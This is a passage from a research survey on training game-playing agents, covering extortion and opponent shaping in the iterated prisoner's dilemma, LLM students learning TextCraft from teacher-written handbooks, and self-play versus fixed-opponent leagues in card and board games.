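*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) helps explain why. It proves that remembering more than the last round brings no advantage against a fixed memory-one opponent, so a learner that knows the opponent's probabilities has no use for anything before the last round. The learner can also learn one way of playing for the row of zeros and another for everything else. Its games against other learners then become ordinary self-play, where defection gives a higher payoff as long as neither side reciprocates.

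Without the label, the learner can judge its opponent only from earlier rounds. It has to watch how the opponent responds and adjust its play, and it does the same when the opponent is another learner. Each learner's moves then affect what the other does later in the game, which doesn't happen at the start of ordinary self-play.

Piche and colleagues' buffer of the learner's past versions may have failed on its own for a related reason. If none of those versions reciprocated, the learner gained nothing by telling them apart.

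### Extortion

A player that adapts to its opponent can also be exploited through its adaptation. Press and Dyson showed that some memory-one strategies can guarantee an unequal split of the gains from cooperation, however the opponent plays. They called this extortion. In their example, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extortioner always gains three times as much over the mutual-defection score as its opponent does:

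extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

The strategy that enforces this is:

| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Extortioner cooperated, opponent defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| Extortioner defected, opponent cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, it produces these average scores per round:

| Opponent | Extortioner's score | Opponent's score |
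|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, for an average of 21/11, or 1.91. This is the most any opponent can get against the extortioner, which earns almost twice as much. A learner that tries only to raise its own score will therefore learn to cooperate every round. In Press and Dyson's numerical tests, learners that improved in small steps always reached the highest score possible against the extortioner.

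Humans sometimes give in to extortion too. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and extortion earned more than a more generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a program. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

An opponent can resist an extortioner by always defecting. It then scores 0.91 points a round less than if it gave in, and the extortioner scores 2.73 less. Resisting makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this kind of resistance and argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

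Two extortioners of this kind each score 1 against each other, the same as under mutual defection. Each would have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. But if one keeps its strategy fixed, the other can raise its own score by cooperating more. When both are learning, both have this incentive, so training can move them away from this outcome.

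### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues argue that the same process produced cooperation in their mixed pool. Varied opponents teach a player to adapt during a game, other learners find out how to extort such a player, and two extorters then push each other towards cooperation. The researchers tested each step separately.

One experiment tested whether a player learns to adapt by facing varied opponents. The player trained only against random memory-one strategies, then played against particular fixed strategies while its moves were tracked through a game. It quickly moved to the best response to each opponent, with no change to its weights. This worked for both PPI and A2C.

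They then froze this player and trained a new one against it. The frozen player could still adapt within a game, but only the new player learned from one game to the next. The new player learned to extort the frozen one by drawing it into cooperation on unequal terms. With A2C, it earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point each player earns from mutual cooperation. With PPI, it earned only about 0.9. That was still more than its opponent earned, but their combined total was lower than two cooperators would have earned. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen PPI player may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better exploiting strategy.

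Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Within a game, each drew the other towards more cooperation, and the weight updates strengthened this effect across games. The PPI pairs became cooperative. The A2C pairs, trained with five seeds, also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues attribute these relapses to unstable training. The absence of fixed strategies may also have contributed, since nothing in these games rewarded the pair for staying adaptive. In the full mixed pool, half of the games still reward adaptation, and A2C players did cooperate there. Adding a few fixed opponents to the last experiment would test this second explanation.

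These experiments used specially prepared players, so they show that each step can happen but don't establish that it did in the mixed pool. Games from early in the mixed training are more direct evidence. In those games, learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds, then cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

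The idea came from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. It studied learning-aware players, which watch a partner through a long series of games while the partner's weights change. These players learned to extort ordinary learners, and two that had already learned to extort became cooperative when trained on each other. A mixed group of ordinary and learning-aware players reached cooperation, but a group of only learning-aware players stayed in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues removed the need for separate groups by using the same network in both roles. The network adapts within a game, as an ordinary learner does between games, and through weight updates it learns to exploit the same adaptation in others.

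More recent work also suggests that extorting ordinary learners is poor preparation for stronger opponents. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide how a player should change its policy after each match. The player faced a copy of itself in 40% of training, an ordinary learner in another 40%, and a player that almost always cooperated or almost always defected in the rest. By the end of a series of matches, an ordinary learner cooperated in about 93% of rounds against the trained player, which cooperated in only 16%. Two copies of the trained player cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

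The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence than it looks, because each copy's reward in those training games was the average of both players' points. The tournament in the same paper is more useful. Lee and colleagues entered their own reconstruction of the learning-aware method, trained only to steer ordinary learners, and it finished last of nine in the prisoner's dilemma. Two other methods trained only against ordinary learners did badly against their own copies in Chicken, a game where each player gains by refusing to give way but both lose heavily if both refuse.

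### Language models that steer a learning opponent

All of these players are small networks. The closest evidence from language models comes from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025), which trained the small model Gemma-2-2b with a method called ShapeLLM. A "shaper" plays five games of 20 rounds each against another copy of the model. The opponent updates its weights after every game, but the shaper updates only after all five, using its total score. A move that loses points early can therefore still be reinforced if it makes the opponent easier to exploit later.

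The average scores per round after training were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The opponent ended with 0.10 points a round, although it could have secured 1 by always defecting. This is worse for the opponent than extortion as Press and Dyson define it, where giving in is the opponent's best reply. The opponent had learned to cooperate and kept cooperating even when defecting would have scored higher. With enough further training against the final shaper, it would probably have returned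 to defection.

The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. An ordinary learner given a summary of the current game did not exploit its opponent in the same way, so the extra information was not enough without an update that covers the whole series.

The same method can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safer. Ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to the better outcome without any change to the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated only after the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The opponent learned to cooperate even though its own reward was still selfish.

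The paper did not train two shapers against each other, so it leaves open whether mutual pressure would lead language models to cooperate.

### How far the result might carry over

The mixed-pool result comes from one game and one family of fixed opponents. Drawing each probability uniformly produces many different strategies, but few close to the familiar ones. Only about one draw in 10,000 has all four of its responses within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's, and the same is true of grim trigger. A player trained on this pool can usually defect early without losing much, since most opponents will eventually cooperate again. Against grim trigger, the same habit would fail, as it did for the probing policy. A pool of memory-one strategies also leaves out opponents that count defections or change their behaviour halfway through a game.

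Weis and colleagues also did not freeze a finished mixed-pool player and train a new learner to beat it. The Advantage Alignment player held up in that test. The test matters here because their explanation depends on players being open to extortion. Two learners of equal ability may push each other into fair cooperation, but a stronger opponent might extort one of them. The A2C results also come from the best settings found in a search, so they show that the method can reach cooperation, but not how reliably it would do so with settings chosen in advance.

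Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a full language model. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale because such models already adapt to what is in the prompt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this. It replaced one scripted opponent with another in the middle of a prisoner's dilemma, and the language models adjusted their play within a few rounds.

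*The Memory Curse* (2026) had language models play without written reasoning and varied how much of the game's history they could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when shown one past round, but only 25% when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost all the time at every length. A longer history can therefore affect models differently, so a method that works for one may not work for another.

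Training against a varied pool does not guarantee that a model will adapt to new opponents. In the hider-and-seeker game of *Beyond Successful Play*, a language model trained against several opponents played better against familiar ones. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, one version gained 1.9 points as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider. The game offers no gains from cooperation, but the result is still relevant to the first step of the argument, that varied opponents teach a player to adapt.

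The compute required is another obstacle. One PPI run uses about 800,000 games of 100 rounds each, or 80 million rounds, not counting simulated ones. This is feasible for a tiny network but would take a great deal of compute for a language model that writes text before every move. A model that already adapts well might need far fewer games, though no one has measured how many.

Text also makes it harder to keep opponents unlabelled. A scripted bot and a language model may format or word their messages differently, and a learner could tell them apart from that alone. It could then learn to treat other learners differently from fixed strategies, as the labelled networks could before they ended in mutual defection. Anyone trying the experiment with language models would need to give all opponents the same message format, or pass on only their moves.

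## Learning a strategy game from four scripted bots

Weis and colleagues drew their fixed opponents at random, so their experiment could not show whether some opponents are better to train against than others. Artiles and colleagues tested this in TextCraft by training copies of the same language model against each of four scripted bots separately and against all four together. They then tested each version against the same eight language models. After full training, the version with the most wins had trained against only one bot, which builds a single kind of fighting unit.

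### Soldiers, marauders and strikers

TextCraft is a war game played on a 32-by-32 grid. Each player starts with a command center and two workers. Workers gather resources, which players use to produce more workers, build barracks and train fighting units there. Players see only the area around their own units and buildings. They win by destroying the enemy's command centers. Both players give orders at the same time in each step, or tick, and games last at most 250 ticks.

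The three basic fighting units beat each other in a circle. Marauders do 40% more damage to soldiers, strikers 20% more to marauders, and soldiers 30% more to strikers, with an equal penalty in the other direction. The units also differ in health, strength, range and price. Combining these figures gives the number of average hits that one unit needs to kill another:

| Attacker | To kill a soldier | To kill a marauder | To kill a striker | Range | Price |
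|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | – | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| Marauder | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| Striker | 8 | 4 | – | 1 | 40 |

The circle of counters is uneven. Strikers counter marauders, but a single striker needs more hits to kill a marauder than the marauder needs to kill it. Strikers win by outnumbering marauders, since three strikers cost as much as two marauders, and only if they get close enough to fight. They do far worse against soldiers, because a striker needs eight hits to kill a soldier and a soldier needs three to kill a striker. Wrongly choosing marauders therefore does much less harm than wrongly choosing strikers.

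### Learning from a handbook

The students were Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They had finished 14th and last in a tournament of 18 models. A stronger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, served as their teacher and changed only their prompts:

1. The student plays four games on a single map against its training opponents.
2. The teacher reads all the games the student has played so far, without the bots' names or the order of the games.
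3. The teacher writes a handbook of at most eight pieces of advice, each saying when it applies and what to do.
4. The student plays the next four games with the handbook in its prompt.

Each round is called a generation. The method draws on *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), in which a model turned recurring steps in its reasoning into short instructions for later problems.

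The teacher writes each handbook from scratch because revising the old one worked badly. In a trial with Haiku, a teacher that saw its previous handbook and the order of the games mostly opened files from the latest generation. Haiku's wins against an older Claude model fell from 14 in 20 games after three generations to 10 after nine, then recovered to 14. With the teacher that started from scratch, Haiku's wins rose from 15 to 18. Each teacher had only one run, but a handbook can evidently overfit to recent games as well as to particular opponents.

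A model can learn from written advice even when its opponent has no weakness to exploit. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5 nano play tic-tac-toe against a perfect player, so a draw was the best possible result. The model reviewed its moves after each game and periodically condensed the reviews into rules. Over ten runs, it drew 87% of its test games, compared with 82% for a version that only stored and looked up past moves. But the model faced the same opponent in training and testing, so the result does not show how the rules would work against anyone else.

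### Five training regimes

Each TextCraft student had five separate training runs. In each of the first four, it played only one bot (Random, Defensive, Economy or Rush). In the fifth, it played one game against each bot in every generation. Artiles and colleagues froze the handbooks after three and six generations, or 12 and 24 training games.

Each frozen handbook then played ten games against each of eight language models, two on each of five maps. Four of the maps were new to the student. None of the opponents had a handbook. They ranged from Claude Opus 5, third in the tournament, down to Haiku, and included a copy of Luna. The wins out of 80 were:

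| Training opponent | Luna, generation 3 | Luna, generation 6 | Haiku, generation 3 | Haiku, generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 58 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| All four | 50 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| Rush | 63 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| Economy | 32 | 23 | 12 | 24 |
| Random | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

Artiles and colleagues did not test the students without a handbook against the same eight models. But Luna had played four of those models without one in the tournament, also in ten games each on the five maps, and had won 17 of 40. Against the same four, it won 35 games with the final Defensive handbook, 17 with the Random one and 13 with the Economy one. Training against an unsuitable bot seems to have helped little or not at all.

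The poor result with the Random bot is unsurprising because beating random play requires little skill. In Rada and Lisý's Connect Four games, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a random player and lost all ten against a search program.

### Two narrow opponents with opposite results

The only bot Luna had learned to beat every time was the Economy bot, which builds only marauders. By the end of training, the instructions in Luna's handbook were to build only strikers, from two barracks, and to attack with 12 to 14 of them. In the test games, strikers made up 99% of Luna's units other than workers. But 83% of the hits by Luna's basic units were in unfavourable matchups. For strikers, the unfavourable matchup is against soldiers. A striker's hit does an average of 5.6 points of damage to a soldier, compared with 9.6 to a marauder. Of Luna's 23 wins, 15 were against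 Haiku and the untrained copy of Luna.

The Defensive bot is equally narrow, since it builds only soldiers. Luna's handbook against it called for five workers, one barracks, one soldier, then a steady supply of marauders. Marauders made up 81% of its units in the test games. It won at least nine games out of ten against five of the eight language models.

This counter transferred partly because some language models also rely on soldiers. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opens with soldiers in almost every game and keeps producing them. Marauders remain useful even when the enemy builds something else. GPT-6 Astra won the tournament with a marauder opening that it used in nearly all its games. Claude Fable 5.1 won only three of the nine games in which it built strikers against this opening.

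Artiles and colleagues' results do not separate these two reasons. Researchers could do so by changing the damage bonuses so that all three units were equally strong overall, then repeating the training. This would show how much of the Defensive bot's value came from its resemblance to later opponents. Some of that value may be luck, because the unit that beats the bot also happens to be a good choice against almost everyone.

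In other respects, the Defensive bot does not play like a language model. Artiles and colleagues compared its games with the tournament games on features such as mining, army size and position. All of its games fell outside the range that covers 95% of the models' play, compared with 65% of the Rush bot's. A training opponent can therefore be useful even if it plays differently overall from later opponents, as long as the response it calls for also works against them. It is harder to measure before training whether opponents are similar in this way.

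Nobody has repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, but the Economy bot would probably cause the same problem. Strikers beat it, so an update that reinforces winning moves would favour strikers. The problem is much easier to spot in a handbook than in a change to billions of weights, because anyone who knows the rules can read advice to build only strikers and predict that it will fail against soldiers.

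### Getting worse after winning every game

After three generations of training against the Rush bot, Luna won 63 test games, as many as with the final Defensive handbook. After six generations it won 44. Luna had won every training game from the second generation on, so the teacher had no new losses to learn from.

As the handbook's advice drifted, its limit on workers rose from 8 or 9 to between 20 and 24, and the average number of workers alive in Luna's test games rose from 8.5 to 14.7. The share of marauders among its other units fell from 66% to 37%. Six extra workers cost 150 resources, as much as a barracks, so this was a considerable shift away from the army. The shift did not make Luna lose any games against the Rush bot, but it probably explains many of the extra losses against language models.

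A reward for winning gives GRPO no training signal when every attempt wins, but the handbook teacher writes new advice in every generation, even when the games provide no reason to change anything. Economy-trained Luna also got worse while winning all its training games, falling from 32 test wins to 23.

Checking each handbook against a few opponents outside the training pool would have caught the decline. Keeping the third-generation Rush handbook would have matched the best result in the comparison. The final test should use different opponents from those used to choose a handbook, because the choice may favour a handbook that happens to suit them.

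### One suitable bot against a mixture

Luna won 50 games after training against all four bots, 13 fewer than after training against the Defensive bot alone, which would be surprising if variety alone made players robust. The gap is probably too large to be chance in the test games, but each student had only one training run per regime, so it could reflect an unusually good or bad handbook. In a separate check of seven Haiku handbooks, all written after training against the four bots, wins against Sonnet ranged from three to seven out of ten.

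The mixed handbook gives Luna no default army. It tells Luna to scout what the enemy is building and then build the counter. The score stayed at 50 at both checkpoints. The advice is sensible against any opponent, but scouting takes time, and Luna has to notice what it sees and change production soon enough. The Defensive handbook avoids this delay by starting marauders almost at once.

Most of the gap between the Defensive and mixed handbooks came from games against weaker opponents. Against Opus, Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Sonnet, Luna won 24 of 40 games with the Defensive handbook and 21 with the mixed one. Eight of the Defensive handbook's 13 extra wins came against GPT-5.6 Terra and the untrained Luna. The mixed training was also at a disadvantage because Luna played only six games against each bot, compared with 24 when it faced one bot throughout.

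Choosing the Defensive bot also requires knowing in advance that it is the right one. After six generations, Luna won about 37 games when averaged over training against each of the four bots alone, compared with 50 after mixed training. For Haiku, the figures were 16 and 20. Both students also won more games with mixed training than the single-bot average after three generations. Mixed training was therefore a reasonable choice for someone who did not know which bot would be most useful, even though it was not the best choice in hindsight.

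The choice of opponent can matter just as much when training changes the model's weights. In *GIFT* (2026), replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash with Qwen3-14B as the only training opponent raised a small model's success rate at tic-tac-toe from 46% to 75%.

Experiments in which language models write game-playing programs give stronger evidence that varied opponents help. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A program developed against one opponent typically beat about 28% of 294 human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all the previous ones, later programs did better against the human-written programs.

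Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, found a similar difference in a capture-the-flag game. One method developed programs against a fixed pool, and they won 78% of games against familiar opponents but only 34% against unfamiliar ones. Another method added each new champion to the pool and doubled the weight of whichever opponent was hardest for it. Its programs won 62% of games against unfamiliar opponents. This method also tested its best programs in more games and used more computation, so the better pool may account for only part of the gain.

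In both experiments the pool grew to include stronger opponents, whereas TextCraft's bots stayed the same. A quarter of TextCraft's mixed training games were against the Random bot, and Luna learned little when Random was its only opponent. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, also found that the choice of practice opponents matters. Nine language models each had an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, and the number of practice games they played against the seven strongest available bots best predicted their scores. But those bots were also among the test opponents, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored well despite practising almost entirely against weaker ones.

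### Stronger opponents and the limits of a plan

Artiles and colleagues trained both students against all four bots for twelve generations in their main experiment. They tested four handbooks from each student in 20 games apiece against Sonnet, Sol and Opus. Luna's win rate against Sonnet rose from 15% without a handbook to 55–75% with the last two handbooks tested. Against Sol it rose from zero to 60%. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Sonnet, but with its final handbook it won 55% of its games against Sonnet and did about as well against Sol.

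To check whether the teacher's own knowledge of strategy could have produced these gains without any games to learn from, Artiles and colleagues had it write a handbook from the rules alone. With that handbook, Haiku won none of ten games against Sonnet, compared with 35 of 70 with the seven handbooks based on games. Those seven came from four independent training runs, and all recommended an army built around marauders.

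The handbook written from the rules covered more possibilities but gave less specific advice. For example, it recommended a mixed army, and a second barracks only if income allowed. Artiles and colleagues suggest that weak models do better with a specific plan than with advice they have to interpret. If so, some of the benefit may come from having a specific plan, whether or not it was learned from games. A handbook written from the rules but with a specific plan to build marauders would help to test this.

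Haiku won no games against Opus, and Luna won only two. Haiku usually began with the marauder opening that had worked against Sonnet, but Opus defeated the attack and Haiku had no effective response. Luna followed its handbook's instruction to respond to marauders with strikers, but this seldom worked. Artiles and colleagues conclude that written instructions can give a weak model a strategy but not the ability to adapt it.

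The comparison of training bots suggests that Luna's trouble with Opus was not only a lack of adaptability. Luna's Defensive handbook, with its nearly fixed plan, won three of ten games against Opus at each checkpoint. The mixed handbook, which adapts more, won two at the first checkpoint and one at the second. These numbers are too small to show that the fixed plan was better.

The results against Sonnet also show a weakness in testing with held-out opponents. Sonnet never appeared in training, but the students had already learned how to fight an army of soldiers by playing against the Defensive bot. A high score against a new opponent may therefore depend on a habit that the opponent shares with one from training.

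## Past selves or fixed opponents in competitive games

In TextCraft, Luna ran out of new mistakes to learn from once it beat a fixed bot every time. Self-play avoids this problem, but in social dilemmas it often ended in mutual defection, even when the pool of opponents included past versions. Competitive games have no cooperation to break down, but self-play can still fail in them if each version beats the one before without the player getting better overall.

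### How self-play can go in circles

A player that trains only against its current self can forget how to beat its older versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article about the company's StarCraft player, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If a learner always plays rock, training moves it to paper, the best response to rock. The same process then moves it to scissors and, in a third step, back to rock, even though each version won every game against its predecessor.

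Fictitious play helps by training each new player against all past versions, weighted equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first player plays rock, the second plays paper. Against an equal mixture of the two, paper averages 0.5 points, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third player also plays paper. The chosen move still changes as more players are added, but the shares of the three moves across the whole collection approach a third each. The newest player still plays a single move, so it loses to any opponent who counters that move.

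Picking opponents with equal probability also wastes games on those the learner already beats. League training keeps the past versions but picks the difficult ones more often. Suppose three stored opponents win 10%, 30% and 60% of their games against the learner. If the league picks them in proportion to those win rates, the strongest plays in 60% of the training games instead of 33%. Its share falls as the learner starts to beat it.

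The best-known league produced AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). Its networks first learned by imitating human games. The main players then played against themselves and past players, more often against those that beat them. Other players, called "exploiters", trained only to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. After 44 days the league had created almost 900 players, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated humans.

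### A league for a card game

*Alpha-Kitten* (November 2026), by Karthik Ragunath Ananda Kumar, describes a much smaller league, in which one setting controls how often the learner plays opponents other than itself. The game is a two-player version of Exploding Kittens. Each player starts with eight cards, including one Defuse, and the 35-card draw pile contains one Exploding Kitten. Anyone who draws it without a Defuse loses. Other cards let a player pass turns to the opponent or cancel the opponent's move. Neither player sees the other's hand, and luck decides many games.

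The players are neural networks, but not language models. Each reads 512 numbers that describe its hand, the discards and the state of the game, and chooses among up to 186 moves. Shared layers feed six smaller networks called experts, and a gate picks two of them for each move. This design seems to matter little here, since using one expert instead of two would have changed fewer than 3% of moves.

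Ananda Kumar first trained five networks with five different algorithms, each for 250,000 games against a random player. In most recipes, a new network then learned to copy a set of teachers before it entered the league. It played 1.25 million league games, and every 10,000 games a frozen copy of it joined the pool for good. The five recipes differed in their teachers and opponents:

| Recipe | Teachers | Fixed opponents in the pool | Minimum share of fixed opponents |
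|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five algorithms and a rule-based bot | 30, varied | None |
| A-plus | Same as A | Same as A | 40% |
| B-grpo | Six stages of the GRPO network | 26, all GRPO | None |
| B-ppo | Six stages of the PPO network | 26, all PPO | None |
| D | None | 1, the random player | None |

This league favoured even matchups over hard ones. If the learner scored x (from 0 to 1) against an opponent, the opponent's weight was x(1 − x). An opponent that the learner beat half the time had a weight of 0.25, and one that it beat 90% or 10% of the time had a weight of 0.09. The program didn't use these weights in 30% of draws. In A-plus, it also restricted 40% of all draws to the fixed opponents.

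Saved versions from all the runs then played each other, and the best 20 met in a playoff with 2,000 games per pair. These 20 also played the random player, the rule-based bot and two open language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as text. The averages for each recipe were:

| Recipe | Average playoff rank | Score of the language models against it | Wins against random | Wins against rule-based bot | Players in the playoff |
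|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-grpo | 5.4 | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 9 |
| D | 10.0 | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 2 |
| A | 14.0 | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 5 |
| A-plus | 17.7 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 3 |
| B-ppo | 18.0 | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 1 |

The A-plus recipe came first against all four outside opponents but near the bottom of the playoff, where its three players finished 16th, 17th and 20th. Recipe A, which is the same except that it lacks the minimum, did worst against the language models, which scored twice as often against A as against A-plus.

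Ananda Kumar suggests that past versions prepare a network for strong players that resemble it, while fixed opponents prepare it for other styles. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by trying several values of the minimum.

The four first places are also weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The random player and the rule-based bot were in A-plus's training pool, so only the two language models, Qwen and Gemma, were new to it. Both were weak at this game. Against the random player, Qwen won exactly half of its games and Gemma won about two thirds. The three A-plus players are also stages of a single training run, and the five recipe A players are stages of another, so one lucky or unlucky run could account for much of the difference between the two groups.

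At least one player had both kinds of strength. The playoff champion, from B-grpo, won all 19 of its matches and also beat the language models in 92.2% of games. The A-plus players beat them in 92.5% to 92.8% of games, a difference within the margin of error.

Some of the trained players also beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In an earlier round with 50 players, this happened in 15% of trios from the top 20, so no ranking could put all three players in the right order.

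### How often the learners met fixed opponents

A minimum of 40% doesn't fix the actual share, because the unrestricted draws can also land on fixed opponents. Ananda Kumar therefore recorded the share during training. For the runs that used GRPO in the league, it fell as past versions filled the pool:

| Recipe | First tenth of training | Middle tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 94% | 66% | 58% |
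| B-grpo | 91% | 45% | 31% |
| B-ppo | 87% | 40% | 28% |
| D | 45% | 6% | 3% |

The restricted draws supply 40 percentage points of A-plus's final 58%. If the other 60% of draws pick a fixed opponent 29% of the time, they add about 17 points (0.6 × 29%), which roughly accounts for the rest.

Recipe A is missing because the program began recording the share only after that recipe had finished training. The effect of the minimum on results is therefore known, but not its effect on exposure. Since A had the same pool as A-plus, its unrestricted draws were probably similar, which would put its final share near 30%. This is only an estimate, since a different learner could have ended up with different opponents.

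By the end of training, recipe D met its only fixed opponent in 3% of games, yet the language models scored less against it than against A or B-ppo. D should have done worst against them if exposure to fixed opponents were the main cause of robustness. These recipes also had different teachers and pools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of exposure. Comparing A with A-plus can, but that comparison needs repeating with more runs.

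### Current self-play in Big 2

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) found less benefit in training against more than the current opponent. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which each player starts with 13 cards and the first to get rid of them all wins. Patwa trained small neural networks for 320,000 games per run, and each run took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop.

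In current self-play, the learner's latest version held all four seats. In a second regime, the other seats went to the current version or to one of up to 20 saved versions. In the third, the learner faced only Smart, a rule-based bot designed to keep useful card combinations together. After training, each player played 1,000 games against three copies of each test bot. One test bot, Greedy, always plays its weakest legal cards. Four equal players would each win 25% of games.

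| Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO: past and current selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO: Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q: current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q: past and current selves | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q: Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

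Monte Carlo Q estimates the value of each move from the final scores of games. With both methods, learners trained against Smart did worse against Smart than learners trained by self-play. With enough games, a learner that plays only Smart should approach the best response to it, so these learners evidently had not reached that point.

Patwa suggests that games against a bot with no randomness keep reaching the same kinds of position, so the learner sees too few others. The learner's current self is always about as strong as the learner, so games against it expose mistakes that still matter. Games against older versions partly repeat what the learner already knows, though Patwa adds that their variety might help in longer training.

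Another, simpler reason may be the amount of training data. In current self-play, the program learned from the moves of all four seats, but against Smart it learned from only one, so the same number of games supplied roughly a quarter as many decisions. A fairer test would give each regime the same number of decisions.

Training against the current self also has only a small advantage over training against past selves. For PPO the difference is between 1.4 and 3.2 points, which chance could produce in tests of this length, although the current self came out ahead in all six comparisons. Each regime had one run per method. Random and Greedy were new opponents for every player, and Smart was new for those trained by self-play, but all three are simple scripts. Patwa did not test the players against trained rivals or their own past versions, where forgetting would be easiest to see.

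### Language models in small board and card games

Self-play also outperformed training against other opponents when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on six games, including Connect Four, Nim and a tiny form of poker. The model played 1,000 games against one opponent, which was either a random player, itself, or a search program at one of six strengths. For every move in every position, they calculated how often the games containing it ended in a win. The model then learned to imitate the moves that won more than half the time and to avoid the others.

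Training on its own games gave the highest average win rate against four test opponents:

| Test opponent | Before training | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 65% |
| Random player | 52% | 70% |
| Search program, 1,000 simulations | 6% | 11% |

The random player and the strongest search program were possible training opponents as well as test opponents. A model trained against either had already met one of its test opponents, while the self-play model had met none, so the overlap can't explain why self-play won. But the self-play model still won no games of Connect Four or Nim against the search program.

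Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how many good and bad moves each kind of game supplied. Self-play gave the most moves, split almost evenly between good and bad, while games against the strongest program gave few good ones. When the researchers duplicated data from games against the weakest search program to match the amount of self-play data, the results got worse. But the copies contained no new positions, so this doesn't show whether more real games against that program would have helped.

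A model can still learn by imitating a strong program. The researchers had two copies of the weakest search program play each other and trained the model on their good moves. Adding self-play afterward raised the model's win rate against the strongest program by another 2.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also used past versions of the model as training opponents. The first trained model played the original one, and the resulting model then played its predecessor. The average win rate rose at first but fell slightly in the third round. They suspect overfitting from repeated training. Forgetting is another possible explanation, because each round used only one past opponent. Testing against all the earlier versions would help to distinguish the two.

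In the prisoner's dilemma, one of their tests on new games, the model's win rate against a random player rose from 37% to 60%. They count this as better strategic reasoning, but if the player with more points wins, the model may just be defecting more often.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with fixed opponents more directly, but judged the results mainly by mathematics and reasoning tests. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. Self-play on all three raised the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training against a random player collapsed, and training against a fixed Mistral or Gemini model helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

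This shows that self-play can be better practice for reasoning. It is weaker evidence about playing strangers, since benchmark questions have no opponent. The self-play model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which it had not trained against, averaged 59.5% across six games, up from 18.7% before self-play. But the original model had done worse than random moves at tic-tac-toe and poker, and the instruction-tuned version, with none of this game training, averaged 57.6%. Much of the improvement may therefore be basic competence that other kinds of training also provide.

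### One training opponent in games of hidden roles

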